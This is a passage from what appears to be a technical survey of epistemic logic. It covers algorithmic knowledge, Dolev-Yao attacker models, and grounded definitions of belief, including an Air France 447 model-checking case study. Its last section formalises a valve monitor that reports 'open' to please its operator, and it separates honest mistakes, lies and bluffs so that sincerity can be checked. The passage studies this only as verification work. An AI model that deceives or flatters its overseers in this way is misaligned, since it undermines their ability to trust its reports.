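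The model specifies which algorithm an agent uses by including it in the agent's local state. Requiring only that some algorithm gives the right answer would be too weak. Halpern and colleagues point out that one trivial program always outputs "Yes" and another always outputs "No", so in any situation one of them is right about whether the agent knows p, but an agent that could run both would not know which to trust. The agent may use different algorithms in different situations, and new information may lead it to a new one.

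The split between an agent's algorithm and its data separates knowing how from knowing that. For example, two blackjack players who see the same cards may use very different algorithms to decide whether to draw another. The boundary is sometimes a matter of choice, since a decryption key could count as data or as part of the decryption program.

The definition leaves out running time, because the algorithm always answers within one step of the run. To represent a slow computation, the modeller has to spread it over several steps. For example, an agent that tries one prime per step could answer "Yes" for 3,233 only after sixteen divisions.

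The definition also tests the agent on a formula that someone else supplies, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. An agent that can multiply can answer "Yes" to "3,233 is 53 times 61" even if it could never have found the factors. To test whether it can find them, an analyst should ask questions that do not contain the answer, such as "is Bob's smaller prime below 30?". The smaller prime must be between 2 and 56, so anyone with an algorithm that answers all such questions correctly could find it with at most six questions, by halving the range each time.

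### What soundness adds

So far, the algorithm's answers need not be correct, so X p is closer to belief than to knowledge. An algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when K p holds and "No" only when K p does not hold. With a sound algorithm, X p implies K p, and therefore p.

The algorithm with ten divisions is sound because it answers "?" when it finds no divisor. If it answered "No" for 3,233, it would be unsound, since the agent does know, in the sense of K, that 3,233 is not prime. An algorithm that always answers "?" is also sound, so soundness doesn't guarantee that an agent will work out any answers.

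An algorithm is complete if it never answers "?". If it is also sound, X and K coincide and the agent is logically omniscient again. Halpern and colleagues therefore suggest requiring definite answers only for certain formulas and local data. For instance, the knowledge-based program for the valve tests only K (valve open) and K (valve closed). An algorithm can answer "Yes" to "the valve is closed" when the reading is "closed", and "No" in every other case. This algorithm is sound and complete for the two tests, so a real device can run the program with X in place of K.

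| Principle | K | X |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows every logical truth | holds | can fail |
| The agent knows every consequence of what it knows | holds | can fail |
| Whatever the agent knows is true | holds | holds if the algorithm is sound |
| If the agent knows p, then K (it knows p) | holds | holds |
| If the agent does not know p, then K (it does not know p) | holds | holds |

For example, the agent algorithmically knows that 3,237 is not prime. This implies "if 3,237 is prime, the valve is open", but the algorithm may answer "?" to that sentence. It may also answer "Yes" to one sentence and "?" to a logically equivalent one.

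The last two principles still hold because the algorithm's answer depends only on the agent's local state, so it is the same in all situations the agent cannot distinguish. But the agent may not algorithmically know that it algorithmically knows p, since its algorithm may be unable to answer questions about itself.

### Awareness, deduction and impossible worlds

In awareness logic (Fagin and Halpern, 1988), each agent has a set of formulas that it is aware of in each state. The agent explicitly knows p when K p holds and p is in the set. Halpern and colleagues show that if we count an agent as aware of p when its algorithm gives a definite answer, and the algorithm is sound, then X p holds exactly when K p holds and the agent is aware of p. The algorithm then determines the awareness set. Without such a source, the modeller chooses the set freely, and Klassen reports Kurt Konolige's complaint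 that this offers no insight into explicit belief.

Konolige proposed giving the agent a base set of facts and some rules of inference, which may be too weak to derive every consequence. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* connects this to K by using the agent's observations both as the starting facts for its deductions and to determine which situations it can distinguish. The properties of X then follow mechanically from the rules. For example, if a rule derives r from p and q, then X p and X q imply X r. The simplest algorithm has no rules and looks up the formula in a stored list, called a belief base.

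Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare several approaches and recommend choosing according to why the agent falls short:

- Awareness suits an agent that lacks a concept, like the operator who has never heard of stuck sensors. It also helps when the modeller does not know the algorithm. If Alice wonders whether Eve has decrypted a message, she can assign probabilities to Eve being aware of its contents without asking how Eve would do it.
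- Algorithmic knowledge suits cases where the modeller can say how the agent computes its answers.
- Impossible worlds suit someone who is simply unsure whether a large number is prime. The model includes one world where it is prime and one where it is not, although one of the two must be contradictory.

Impossible worlds can also model imperfect judgments of probability. For example, an agent may assign probabilities to "the number is prime" and "the number is not prime" that do not add up to 1, which awareness logic rules out. But no run passes through an impossible world, so the modeller has to invent these worlds instead of taking them from the reachable states. Halpern and Pucella acknowledge that it is not always clear which impossible worlds to include. Algorithmic knowledge is easier to ground, because the algorithm can be the program that the agent runs.

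### Attackers as algorithms

In *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, Halpern and Pucella (2012) use algorithmic knowledge to describe what an attacker can do. Their basic fact "the intruder has m" is true when m is part of a message the intruder has seen, even if m is encrypted. The intruder always knows this fact in the sense of K, so the secrecy requirement becomes

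always not X_intruder (the intruder has m)

The standard attacker in protocol analysis goes back to Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao (1983). It can take messages apart, decrypt them with keys it has, and build and replay messages, but cannot break encryption. To decide whether this intruder can extract m, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the keys the intruder had at the beginning.
2. Go through all the intercepted messages, open whatever these keys open, and add any keys found inside.
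3. Repeat step 2 until it yields no new keys.
4. Answer "Yes" if m appears in a part that the intruder can now read, and "?" otherwise.

In an example based on one of Pucella's, the intruder starts with no keys and intercepts three messages. The first contains m and can be decrypted with key A. The second contains key A and can be decrypted with key B. The third contains key B, unencrypted. The first pass finds key B, the second finds key A, and a third finds nothing new. The intruder can now read m, so the answer is "Yes". Without the third message, the answer is "?", although K (the intruder has m) is still true.

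Halpern and Pucella prove that the algorithm answers "Yes" exactly when the Dolev-Yao rules derive m, and that the intruder then does have m.

An active intruder can also send messages, but only those it can build from parts it can read. Its algorithm therefore helps determine which runs are possible, and so what the other agents know. Suppose Alice tests whether Bob is there by sending him an encrypted random number. A reply containing the number proves that Bob is there only if the intruder could not have extracted the number. In the model, K describes what Alice can conclude about the protocol and X describes what the intruder can compute, as in "Alice knows that the intruder cannot compute the number".

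The modeller must also decide whether other agents may deliberately start an exchange with the intruder. Analysts of the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which uses such random numbers, long assumed they would not. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found that the protocol fails if the intruder is an insider.

The Dolev-Yao model doesn't cover some attacks. If a careless agent sends its secret key one bit at a time, an intruder who knows the protocol can put the key together, but the Dolev-Yao rules do not allow this. A rule that lets the intruder join bits into keys would be too strong, because after seeing one 0 and one 1 it could build every possible key. Halpern and Pucella instead add an algorithm that checks whether the recorded bits form the key in question. The combined intruder runs the Dolev-Yao algorithm first, and runs the new one only if the first doesn't return "Yes".

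Lowe also described an attacker who guesses. In a simple login protocol, a server sends Alice a random number, and she returns it encrypted with her password. An eavesdropper who sees both messages can guess a password, encrypt the number with it and compare the result with Alice's reply, all without contacting the server. If the password is a four-digit code, the eavesdropper needs at most 10,000 guesses.

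The algorithm for this attacker first runs the Dolev-Yao steps. If they fail, it temporarily adds the guess to what the intruder has and looks for confirmation. A guess is confirmed, for example, if it lets the intruder derive a message it has already intercepted, or derive the same message in two different ways.

| After seeing the random number and Alice's reply | Does the eavesdropper have the password? |
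|---|---|
| K | yes, if no other password gives the same reply |
| X with the Dolev-Yao algorithm | no |
| X with the guessing algorithm | yes |

Here too, the algorithm only has to check a password, not find one, because the question already contains the password. If Alice used a long random key that nobody could ever guess, the algorithm would still answer "Yes" when asked about that key. A modeller who wants to count only realistic guesses should restrict them, for example to a list of common passwords.

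An attacker's algorithm may also be randomised and sometimes wrong. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, treat such an algorithm's answers as evidence. For example, each round of a standard randomised primality test always accepts a prime and accepts a composite number with probability at most 1/4. A composite number therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten independent rounds. Passing them is strong evidence that a number is prime, but the probability that it is prime also depends on how likely that was beforehand.

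### Where the algorithm comes from

The main objection to algorithmic knowledge is that the choice of algorithm entirely determines what an agent knows. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that X has no interesting properties without constraints on the algorithm. A modeller could give the valve agent an algorithm that always answers "Yes", and the agent would then algorithmically know that the valve is both open and closed. Hector Levesque raised a similar objection to Konolige's choice of inference rules, calling it ad hoc. Halpern and Pucella agree that anyone who uses an algorithmic model has to explain where the algorithm comes from.

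If we have a device's program, the program can supply the algorithm. Halpern and colleagues argue that engineers often use "knows" in this sense. For example, designers who say that a sender knows its message has arrived usually mean that it has received an acknowledgement. The sender keeps sending until it gets one, even if a message from a third computer has already implied that the first message arrived. X can represent this test for an acknowledgement.

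If we don't have the program, as with an unknown attacker, Halpern and Pucella suggest including runs for every algorithm in a class, such as all those that run in polynomial time. The secret must then be safe in all of those runs. The result depends on the class instead of on one guess about the attacker.

Another way to avoid committing to one algorithm is to grade beliefs by effort. Klassen develops a logic with numbered levels, where a sentence is in a level if the agent can conclude it with at most that much effort. The logic describes what an agent would believe after a given amount of effort, but not how much effort it actually spends. Klassen says that describing human reasoning requires a better measure of effort.

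Another objection is that an agent may contain several algorithms that disagree. If all of them are sound, one can still return "Yes" where another returns "?", and a combined algorithm that returns "Yes" whenever any of them does is also sound. If one returns "Yes" where another returns "No", at least one of them is unsound, because K p cannot both hold and fail.

The definition doesn't determine which of two unsound algorithms represents what the agent knows. Suppose a monitor's display routine returns "Yes" for "the valve is open" whenever the reading is "open", while its alarm routine returns "No" because the sensor may be stuck. One could define a separate X for each routine, but then there is no single answer for the whole agent. One could instead count only the routine that controls the action of interest, but then the answer depends on the action. The same problem arises when researchers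 train a readout to extract a neural network's knowledge.

### What checking costs

For an agent with finitely many local states, X is easy to add to the labelling algorithm. To find where X p holds, a model checker runs the agent's algorithm on p once for each reachable local state and marks the states where the algorithm answers "Yes". With 1,000 local states and one millisecond per answer, this takes a second. The running time depends on the agent's algorithm, and the model checker does not need to compare indistinguishable states.

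X p can then serve as a basic fact. The formula "the auditor knows that the clerk can work out p" therefore has alternation depth 1, whereas "the auditor knows that the clerk knows p" has depth 2. If the clerk has finite storage and the auditor has perfect recall, the lower depth removes one exponential from the complexity of model checking.

To check that "Yes" answers are sound, the checker only needs to look for a reachable state where the algorithm answers "Yes" and p is false. This is enough because the local state determines the answer, so "always (X p → K p)" is true exactly when "always (X p → p)" is, by the same argument that reduced honest assertion to accuracy. For "No" answers, the checker still has to compute K p. Each check covers only one of infinitely many formulas, so showing soundness for all of them requires a proof, like the one for the Dolev-Yao algorithm.

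Pucella shows that deciding whether any model makes a given formula of his logic true is NP-complete with one agent. With several agents it is PSPACE-complete. These are the same classes as for K without X, so adding deductive knowledge does not raise the worst-case complexity.

Halpern and Pucella offer a language for specifying attackers but no automated tool. They expect that researchers could extend existing model-checking methods to restricted attackers, such as a Dolev-Yao intruder that also guesses at random. For attackers whose only limit is polynomial running time, they think proofs may need techniques from cryptography.

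## Belief defined by an agent's state

An agent whose algorithm answers "Yes" to a false sentence has something like a false belief, but that belief is only the output of one routine. Several researchers have instead defined belief, like K, as truth in a set of reachable situations.

K cannot serve as belief, because K p implies p. Suppose the valve is closed but its sensor is stuck on "open". An operator would naturally say that the device wrongly believes the valve is open. With K we can say only that the device does not know the valve's position.

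### What belief keeps from knowledge

Most logics of belief replace the truth principle of S5 with consistency, which says that an agent never believes both p and not p. They keep the other four principles. The result is KD45, named for distribution (K), consistency (D), and positive and negative introspection (4 and 5). In a Kripke model, consistency requires every world to link to at least one world, which need not be itself.

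A KD45 agent is still logically omniscient. It also believes that each of its own beliefs is true. If it believes p, it believes the weaker statement "if I believe p, then p". If it does not believe p, then by negative introspection it believes that it does not, so it again believes that statement. The agent can therefore be wrong about whether the valve is open, but it can't believe "I believe that the valve is open, and it is closed".

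A definition of belief that allows false beliefs has to leave out some of the situations that K covers, sometimes including the actual one. The agent's local state can't determine which ones to leave out, because the reading "open" is the same in all three states that produce it, so the definition needs something else to select among them.

With such an ingredient, we can define B p ("the agent believes p") to hold when p is true in every selected situation. If the selection depends only on the local state, both introspection principles hold for the same reason as with K. The agent also believes everything it knows. Its beliefs are consistent as long as at least one situation is always selected. If none is selected, every statement is vacuously true in all selected situations, so the agent believes everything, including both p and not p.

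### Truth in the normal states

The simplest approach uses a list of normal states, in which the system works as the modeller assumes. The agent believes p if p holds in every reachable normal state where the agent has its current local state.

This definition adapts an idea from *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, in which Lomuscio and Sergot wanted to describe agents that break their protocols. They divide each agent's local states into green ones, which its specification allows, and red ones. Agent i knows a fact on the assumption that agent j works correctly if the fact holds in every situation that i cannot distinguish from the actual one and in which j's state is green. This operator satisfies distribution and both introspection principles but not the truth principle. Lomuscio and Sergot call it a kind of knowledge, and they suggest only at the end that green could also mean "normal", which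 might give a model of defeasible knowledge.

They apply the operator to the bit protocol. Suppose the receiver may wrongly send an acknowledgement before it has the bit. Then a sender that gets an acknowledgement does not know that the receiver has the bit, but it does know this on the assumption that the receiver works correctly. If a third agent blocks wrong acknowledgements, the sender needs to assume only that this third agent works.

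For the valve, let the normal states be those with a working sensor.

| Actual state | Reading | Does the agent know that the valve is open? | Does it believe so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| open/working | "open" | no | yes, rightly |
| open/stuck | "open" | no | yes, rightly |
| closed/stuck | "open" | no | yes, wrongly |
| closed/working | "closed" | no | no |

The stuck states stay in the run space, so the model still contains the state in which the agent is wrong, and an analyst can look for false beliefs.

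Checking this kind of belief takes no new algorithm, because B p is equivalent to K (normal → p). In the ISPL program for the valve, the modeller only has to add a basic fact and a formula:

```
sensor_ok if Environment.sensor=working;              -- under Evaluation

AG(reads_open -> K(Monitor, sensor_ok -> valve_open)); -- true
```

The complexity results for K therefore also apply to B, including the extra exponential under perfect recall each time a formula switches agents.

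Lomuscio and Sergot note that one could also mark whole runs as green or red. The choice affects what an agent believes about the future. Suppose a working sensor may stick later. If the modeller marks states, the agent does not believe that its sensor will still work tomorrow, because some runs that are normal now become abnormal. The agent does believe it if the modeller marks runs and defines a normal run as one in which the sensor never sticks.

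### Plausibility rankings

Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems* (1997) defines belief using degrees of normality. In a simple version of their approach, the modeller gives each run a rank, 0 for unsurprising and higher numbers for more surprising. The agent believes p if p holds in the lowest-ranked of the situations it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Their general definition also allows plausibilities that are not numbers and runs whose plausibilities cannot be compared.

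If runs with a working sensor have rank 0 and runs with a stuck one have rank 1, the verdicts are the same as in the table above. The two definitions differ only when an agent's local state rules out every run of rank 0. The agent then selects the runs of rank 1, so its selection is never empty and its beliefs remain consistent. The ranking stays fixed while the agent's observations rule out runs, so beliefs change without a separate revision rule.

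A model checker can again reduce B to K. For each rank r, it tests whether the agent considers some situation of rank r or lower possible, and whether p holds in all such situations. The agent believes p if both tests succeed for at least one r. With three ranks, this takes at most six tests with K, none nested in another. However, the rank has to be part of the state. If every fault adds 1 to a run's rank and faults can keep happening, the ranks grow without limit and the state space becomes infinite.

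### Certainty and mistaken perception

*A Computationally Grounded Logic of Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (Su, Sattar and colleagues, 2005) defines knowledge, belief and certainty on an extended kind of interpreted system. In this logic, certainty implies belief, and whatever an agent is certain of appears to the agent to be knowledge.

In ordinary interpreted systems, an agent correctly perceives whatever part of the environment is visible to it. In Su and Sattar's related model, the agent may misperceive this part without being aware of it. An agent knows p if p holds in all the states that it cannot distinguish from the current one using only its correct observations.

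In the valve example, we can treat the valve's position as visible and the reading as the agent's perception of it. An agent that takes its reading at face value is certain that the valve is open whenever the reading is "open". The sensor's condition is hidden, so the agent is not certain that the sensor works, but it believes so if the modeller treats only working sensors as plausible.

Knowledge in this sense differs from K. In the state open/working, the reading is correct and the agent knows that the valve is open. In closed/stuck, the reading is wrong, so the agent doesn't know that the valve is open. Without a correct observation, it also can't rule out open/working, so it doesn't know that it doesn't know, and negative introspection fails. In open/stuck, the reading is correct only by luck, but the agent still counts as knowing that the valve is open. Many philosophers would deny that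 this is knowledge, just as they would deny that someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock knows the time.

Here the modeller specifies what each observation is supposed to show and which hidden conditions are plausible. Su and colleagues prove that deciding whether a formula holds in all systems of this kind is PSPACE-complete. For agents that can introspect their own beliefs and certainty, it is co-NP-complete, as for ordinary propositional logic. *Computationally Grounded Model of BDI-Agents* (Su, Sattar and colleagues, 2005) proposes techniques for the separate problem of checking a formula in one given system, in a logic where beliefs depend on an agent's observations.

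### Degrees of belief

An agent might also believe p to a degree. *A computationally grounded, weighted doxastic logic* (Chen, Primiero and colleagues, 2016) presents COGWED, which adds operators such as "the agent believes p with degree at least 0.9" to CTLK. In its first semantics, the degree of belief in p is the proportion of states where p is true among the reachable states that the agent can't distinguish from the current one. Belief with degree 1 is therefore the same as knowledge (K).

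The sensor reads "open" in three states, and the valve is open in two of them, so the agent believes to degree 2/3 that the valve is open. It also believes to degree 2/3 that the sensor is stuck, which seems far too high for a sensor that rarely sticks. The count treats all indistinguishable states as equally likely. Chen and colleagues defend this as the assumption that adds the least information when the modeller has no probabilities.

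Nobody has to supply weights, but the result depends on how the modeller describes the states. Suppose the modeller distinguishes sensors stuck by ice from sensors stuck by rust. Five states now have the reading "open", and the valve is open in three of them, so the degree falls to 3/5 although the plant has not changed.

We could say that an agent believes p outright when its degree of belief reaches some threshold, such as 0.6. The valve agent would then believe that the valve is open and that the sensor is stuck. But it would not believe that both are true, because both are true in only one of the three states. Threshold belief therefore violates the distribution principle, so KD45 does not describe it.

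COGWED's second semantics uses probabilities for the system's transitions. The difficulty is that agents without memory don't know how much time has passed. In Chen and colleagues' example, a device starts in working order and breaks with probability 10% at each step, and the agent cannot see whether it is broken. In the long run, the device is certain to break. But it would be odd for the agent to be sure of this from the start. They therefore give moment n the weight (1 − β)βⁿ, where β is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The agent's degree of belief that the device is broken is then

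0.1β / (1 − 0.9β)

which is about 9% for β = 0.5, 47% for β = 0.9 and 91% for β = 0.99. The modeller has to choose β to suit the situation.

Suppose again that the valve is open half the time and the sensor is stuck with probability 1%, and that neither changes during a run. The choice of β then makes no difference, and an agent that reads "open" believes with degree 99% that the valve is open.

Both semantics add only polynomial time to the labelling algorithm. For counting, the program computes the proportion in each group of indistinguishable states. Chen and colleagues' prototype checked that, to a cryptographer who did not pay, each of the others is equally likely to have paid, which took 0.1 seconds for three cryptographers and 47 seconds for fourteen. With probabilities, the program has to solve a system of linear equations, which took about 10 seconds for 1,000 states and 26 minutes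 for 10,000.

### A pilot's degree of belief in a stall

Chen and colleagues tested COGWED on a model of Air France flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Its speed sensors, the Pitot tubes, froze, and the pilots did not realise that the aircraft had stalled.

They adapted a simulation by researchers at NASA. The pilot's local state contains the observed temperature, speed, vertical speed, altitude and attitude (whether the nose points up or down), and the pilot can also see whether the autopilot is on. The stall warning never sounds without a stall, but to prevent false alarms near the ground, it switches off at very low speeds, even if the aircraft is still stalling. The simulation started in normal flight at 38,000 feet, and the researchers then made sensors fail in all possible combinations. About 160,000 of the 200 million possible states were reachable.

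The formula they checked was

it is possible to reach a state where (the aircraft is stalling and the pilot believes this with degree below 0.05)

There are 25 such states, and the degree is below 1.5% in five of them. In these five, the Pitot tubes are frozen, the speed reading may be wrong, the nose points up and the true speed is so low that the stall warning is silent. If the pilot correctly lowers the nose, the aircraft speeds up and the warning starts again, so the right action seems to cause a stall. Generating the states took less than a minute, and checking the formula took less than eight seconds.

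Chen and colleagues suggest adding a light that shows when the speed is too low for the stall warning to work, which would reduce the number of states the pilot considers possible. They do not claim that their model accurately represents the accident. The simulation contained no failure rates, so they counted states, and the 1.5% figure depends partly on how finely the model divides speed, temperature and the other quantities. The figure does not estimate how strongly the real pilots suspected a stall. The case study is more convincing as a way of finding dangerous situations, because an engineer can examine each of the five states.

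### Belief bases

In the approaches so far, someone outside the agent chooses what is normal, plausible or likely. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) instead defines belief from the agent's state, which includes a belief base, the set of formulas that the agent stores. The agent explicitly believes the formulas in its base. It implicitly believes whatever is true in every state that satisfies all of those formulas and the facts that all the agents take for granted. Explicit beliefs can be false, unlike explicit knowledge in awareness logic.

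Suppose all the agents take for granted the rule that links valve, sensor and reading. If the valve agent stores "the reading is 'open'" and "the sensor works", it implicitly believes that the valve is open. This belief may be false, because the sensor may not work. If the agent stores only the reading, it has no belief about the valve's position.

The base does not have to be consistent. If no state satisfies all its formulas, the agent implicitly believes every formula. Introspection may also fail, because the agent may have a different base in some of the states that satisfy its current one. The modeller can guarantee introspection by counting only the states in which the agent's base is the same, which restores the earlier condition that the agent's local state is unchanged.

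A belief base describes the agent's possible states compactly, so checking formulas against it can take a long time even when the input is short. According to *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (2019), the problem is PSPACE-hard. It takes only polynomial time on a Kripke model that lists all the worlds, but that list can be exponentially long. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (De Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) uses belief bases to represent motivation as well as belief, and its model checking problem is PSPACE-complete.

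*Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing* (2023) presents a program that checks statements about everything an agent believes. An agent "only believes" p if it believes p and only what follows from p. A designer can use this operator to require that a monitor believe the reading is "open" but assume nothing about the sensor.

Belief bases can also be used to define the strength of a belief without counting states. In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Graded Belief*, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2021) measure strength by what an agent would still believe if it lost k pieces of information from its base. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) give each stored formula a weight. A state's implausibility is the total weight of the stored formulas that are false in it, and the agent believes p with strength at least k if p holds in all states with implausibility up to k. For a group, they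 add up the members' weights.

Suppose the valve agent stores "the reading is 'open'" with weight 5 and "the sensor works" with weight 3. A colleague stores "the valve is closed" with weight 2.

| State | Implausibility for the valve agent | For the colleague | For both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| open/working | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| open/stuck | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| closed/stuck | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| closed/working | 5 | 0 | 5 |

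The valve agent believes with strength 2 that the valve is open, because it is open in every state with implausibility up to 2. No state has implausibility 0 for the pair, so their combined base is inconsistent. Lorini and Rozplokhas measure how strongly a group disagrees by the lowest implausibility of any state, which is 2 here. The pair also believes with strength 2 that the valve is open, because open/working is their only state with implausibility up to 2. Lorini and Rozplokhas prove that deciding whether a formula of their logic can be true is PSPACE-complete.

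If a device's program stores sentences and draws conclusions from them, an engineer can read its belief base from memory. The valve agent in the earlier sections stores only a reading, so the modeller has to supply its base. Adding "the sensor works" to that base is the same choice as marking states with a working sensor as normal.

### When the evidence is abnormal

To test the definitions on harder cases, suppose the agent can also see a maintenance lamp. The lamp should be on exactly when the sensor is stuck, but it can be on when the sensor works or off when the sensor is stuck. In the normal states, the sensor works and the lamp is off.

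The agent reads "open" and the lamp comes on. Either the sensor is stuck or the lamp is wrong, so no normal state fits what the agent sees. In the table, a stuck sensor gets one point in the ranking and a wrong lamp gets two. The probabilities are the same as before, and the lamp is wrong 5% of the time.

| Definition | Beliefs with the lamp off | Beliefs with the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal states | the valve is open | everything, including that the valve is open and that it is closed |
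| Ranking | the valve is open | the sensor is stuck; no belief about the valve |
| Observations at face value | the valve is open and the sensor works | the valve is open and the sensor is stuck |
| Counting states | the valve is open, with degree 2/3 | the same |
| Probabilities | the valve is open, with degree 99.95% | the valve is open, with degree 86% |
| Belief base with "the sensor works" and "the lamp is right" | the valve is open | everything, until the agent revises its base |

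The normal-state definition gives the worst result. Lomuscio and Sergot expected the logic of their operator to be K45, which allows inconsistent beliefs, and the lamp example shows why. An analyst can detect such cases by checking whether the agent can ever know that the state is not normal. One repair is to have the agent, in these cases, believe only what it knows, which amounts to a two-level ranking. With the lamp on, the agent then believes only that the valve is open or the sensor is stuck.

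The problem with counting is that it gives the same degrees of belief whether the lamp is on or off, because all three combinations of valve and sensor that fit the reading "open" are possible in both cases. An agent that takes its observations at face value trusts a sensor's reading even when it is certain that the sensor is stuck.

*Multi-Agent Belief Base Revision* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2022) divides each belief base into a core, which never changes, and a mutable part, which may change when new information arrives. The valve agent's core could contain the reading and the state of the lamp, and its mutable part could contain the assumptions "the sensor works" and "the lamp is right". If the agent gives up only the assumption about the lamp, it still believes that the valve is open. If it gives up only the assumption about the sensor, it believes that the sensor is stuck and has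 no belief about the valve.

How an agent absorbs a surprise also depends on its memory. Suppose the sensor's condition never changes and every wrong signal from the lamp adds 2 to a run's rank. The lamp is on at moments 0 and 1 and off at moment 2, and the reading is always "open". If the sensor works, the lamp was wrong twice, so the rank is 4. If the sensor is stuck, the lamp was wrong once, so the rank is 3, with 1 for the stuck sensor and 2 for the wrong signal. An agent with perfect recall therefore still believes that the sensor is stuck. Under observational semantics, the agent would consider only the present signal. If the ranking also depended only on that signal, the agent would go back to believing that the valve is open as soon as the lamp went off.

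### When modellers disagree

Suppose a second modeller thinks that lamps fail more easily than sensors, so she gives two points to a stuck sensor and one to a wrong lamp. When the lamp is on, her lowest-ranked state has an open valve, a working sensor and a wrong lamp. She therefore concludes that the agent believes the valve is open, while the first modeller concludes that it believes the sensor is stuck. Both describe the same device in the same state and agree on which states are reachable.

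Modellers can also disagree about what an agent knows, but only if they disagree about the run space or about what information the agent has. An engineer can settle a disagreement about the run space by finding out whether the sensor can stick. Measuring failure rates may persuade one of our two modellers to change her ranking, but no measurement determines how rare a fault must be to count as abnormal. If the modellers use probabilities instead, they disagree about numbers they can measure, though they still have to choose a threshold if they want a yes-or-no belief.

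The modellers can find the beliefs they agree on by checking which ones the agent has under both of their assumptions. With normal states, a single check is enough if they count a state as normal whenever either of them does. Marking more states as normal can only remove the agent's beliefs in plain facts, just as adding reachable states can only remove its knowledge of them. If one modeller considers every reachable state normal, the beliefs they agree on are exactly what the agent knows.

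If the agent stores sentences, its memory may determine what it believes, because the weights or the choice of core are part of its program. But someone still has to work out what the stored sentences mean. For example, if the program sets a variable named sensor_ok once and never uses it, the variable is weak evidence that the device believes anything about its sensor.

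## Lying, bluffing and deceiving as formulas

Suppose a monitor reports that a closed valve is open. Its sensor may be stuck, or the monitor may have the right reading and report something else. The report is false either way, but most people would call it a lie only in the second case. The two cases differ in what the monitor believes, so a grounded definition of belief lets us write the difference as a formula.

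The logician Hans van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, sorts announcements by the speaker's belief:

| What agent a believes when it says p | Formula | Kind of announcement |
|---|---|---|
| p | B_a p | truthful |
| not p | B_a not p | lying |
| neither | not B_a p and not B_a not p | bluffing |

If the agent's beliefs are consistent, exactly one row applies. "Truthful" means the agent believes what it says, so a truthful announcement can be false. "Bluffing" could also cover every assertion the speaker does not believe, which would make lying a kind of bluffing. Van Ditmarsch separates the two because people usually think that saying something one believes to be false is worse than, or at least different from, saying something one does not believe to be true.

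### An honest mistake, a lie and a bluff

The valve agent needs two additions before it can lie, bluff and deceive. First, the sensor can restart whatever the state of the valve and the sensor, and the reading is blank while it does. Second, the agent's local state gets a bit called "please the operator", because the operator would like to hear that the valve is open. While the bit is on, the agent always says that the valve is open. Otherwise it reports its reading, or stays silent if the reading is blank.

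The system now has sixteen reachable global states, and the agent has six local states. A state is normal if the sensor works, whatever the bit and whether or not the reading is blank. As before, the agent believes p if p holds in every reachable normal state in which the agent has its current local state.

| Reading | Belief about the valve | Says with the bit off | Says with the bit on |
|---|---|---|---|
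| "open" | it is open | "open" | "open" |
| "closed" | it is closed | "closed" | "open" |
| blank | none | nothing | "open" |

When the reading is blank, the agent has no belief about whether the valve is open, because the valve is open in some normal states with that reading and closed in others. In each of the following states, the agent says that the valve is open.

| | Valve | Sensor | Reading | Bit |
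|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | closed | stuck | "open" | off |
| Lie | closed | working | "closed" | on |
| Bluff | open | working | blank | on |

The bluff happens to be true here, but it would still be a bluff if the valve were closed, because the agent's local state would be the same.

### "Always sincere" and "never lies"

A designer can require two things of an agent's assertions:

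- Always sincere: always (the agent says p → B p)
- Never lies: always not (the agent says p and B not p)

Since B p is equivalent to K (normal → p), MCMAS can check both. If the modeller adds the blank reading and the bit to the ISPL program, the new lines are:

```
says_open if Monitor.reading=open or Monitor.please=true;  -- under Evaluation

AG(says_open -> K(Monitor, sensor_ok -> valve_open));      -- always sincere: false
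AG(says_open -> !K(Monitor, sensor_ok -> valve_closed));   -- never lies: false
```

An early version of MCMAS, which Lomuscio and colleagues described, also had built-in operators for correct behaviour.

The next table compares three programs for the agent. The last one behaves as if the bit were always on.

| Program | Always accurate | Accurate in normal states | Always sincere | Never lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
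| Reports its reading, silent when blank | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reports its reading, says "open" when blank | no | no | no | yes |
| Always says "open" | no | no | no | no |

None of them is always accurate, because the sensor can stick. "Never lies" permits honest mistakes and bluffs, while "always sincere" permits only honest mistakes.

### Sincerity as accuracy in normal states

The two middle columns of the table agree for a general reason. If the local state determines what the agent says, the agent is always sincere exactly when its assertions are accurate in the normal states:

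always (normal and the agent says p → p)

The argument that reduced "says only what it knows" to accuracy also works here, restricted to normal states. In a normal state, whatever the agent believes is true, and an agent that says p in one state also says it in every normal state with the same local state.

The equivalence also holds for belief defined by a plausibility ranking, if we replace the normal states with the lowest-ranked situations for each local state. To test sincerity, a model checker therefore only has to look for a normal state with a false assertion.

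"Never lies" doesn't reduce to accuracy in this way. When an agent says p in a local state, the assertion is truthful if p is true in all the normal states that share that local state, a lie if p is true in none of them, and a bluff if p is true in only some. A single false report in a normal state shows that the agent is insincere, but the checker has to compare several states to tell whether the report was a lie or a bluff.

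If no normal state fits the agent's local state, the agent believes everything, and each of its assertions counts as both truthful and a lie. This would happen with the maintenance lamp from the last section, so the modeller needs one of the repairs described there.

The verdicts also depend on which states the modeller counts as normal. Adding normal states can turn a lie into a bluff but never a bluff into a lie, so a modeller who counts many states as normal may miss lies. For example, suppose the earlier program that stores an estimate of the valve's position and reports the opposite may have correct or reversed wiring. If only correct wiring is normal, every report is a lie, even when the wiring is reversed and the reports are true. If only reversed wiring is normal, the program is always sincere.

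A belief base avoids this dependence, because an agent is sincere if the sentence it asserts is in its base, whether or not the sentence is accurate. The program would then be lying under either wiring, provided its stored estimate means what the modeller takes it to mean.

### Whether a liar must want to be believed

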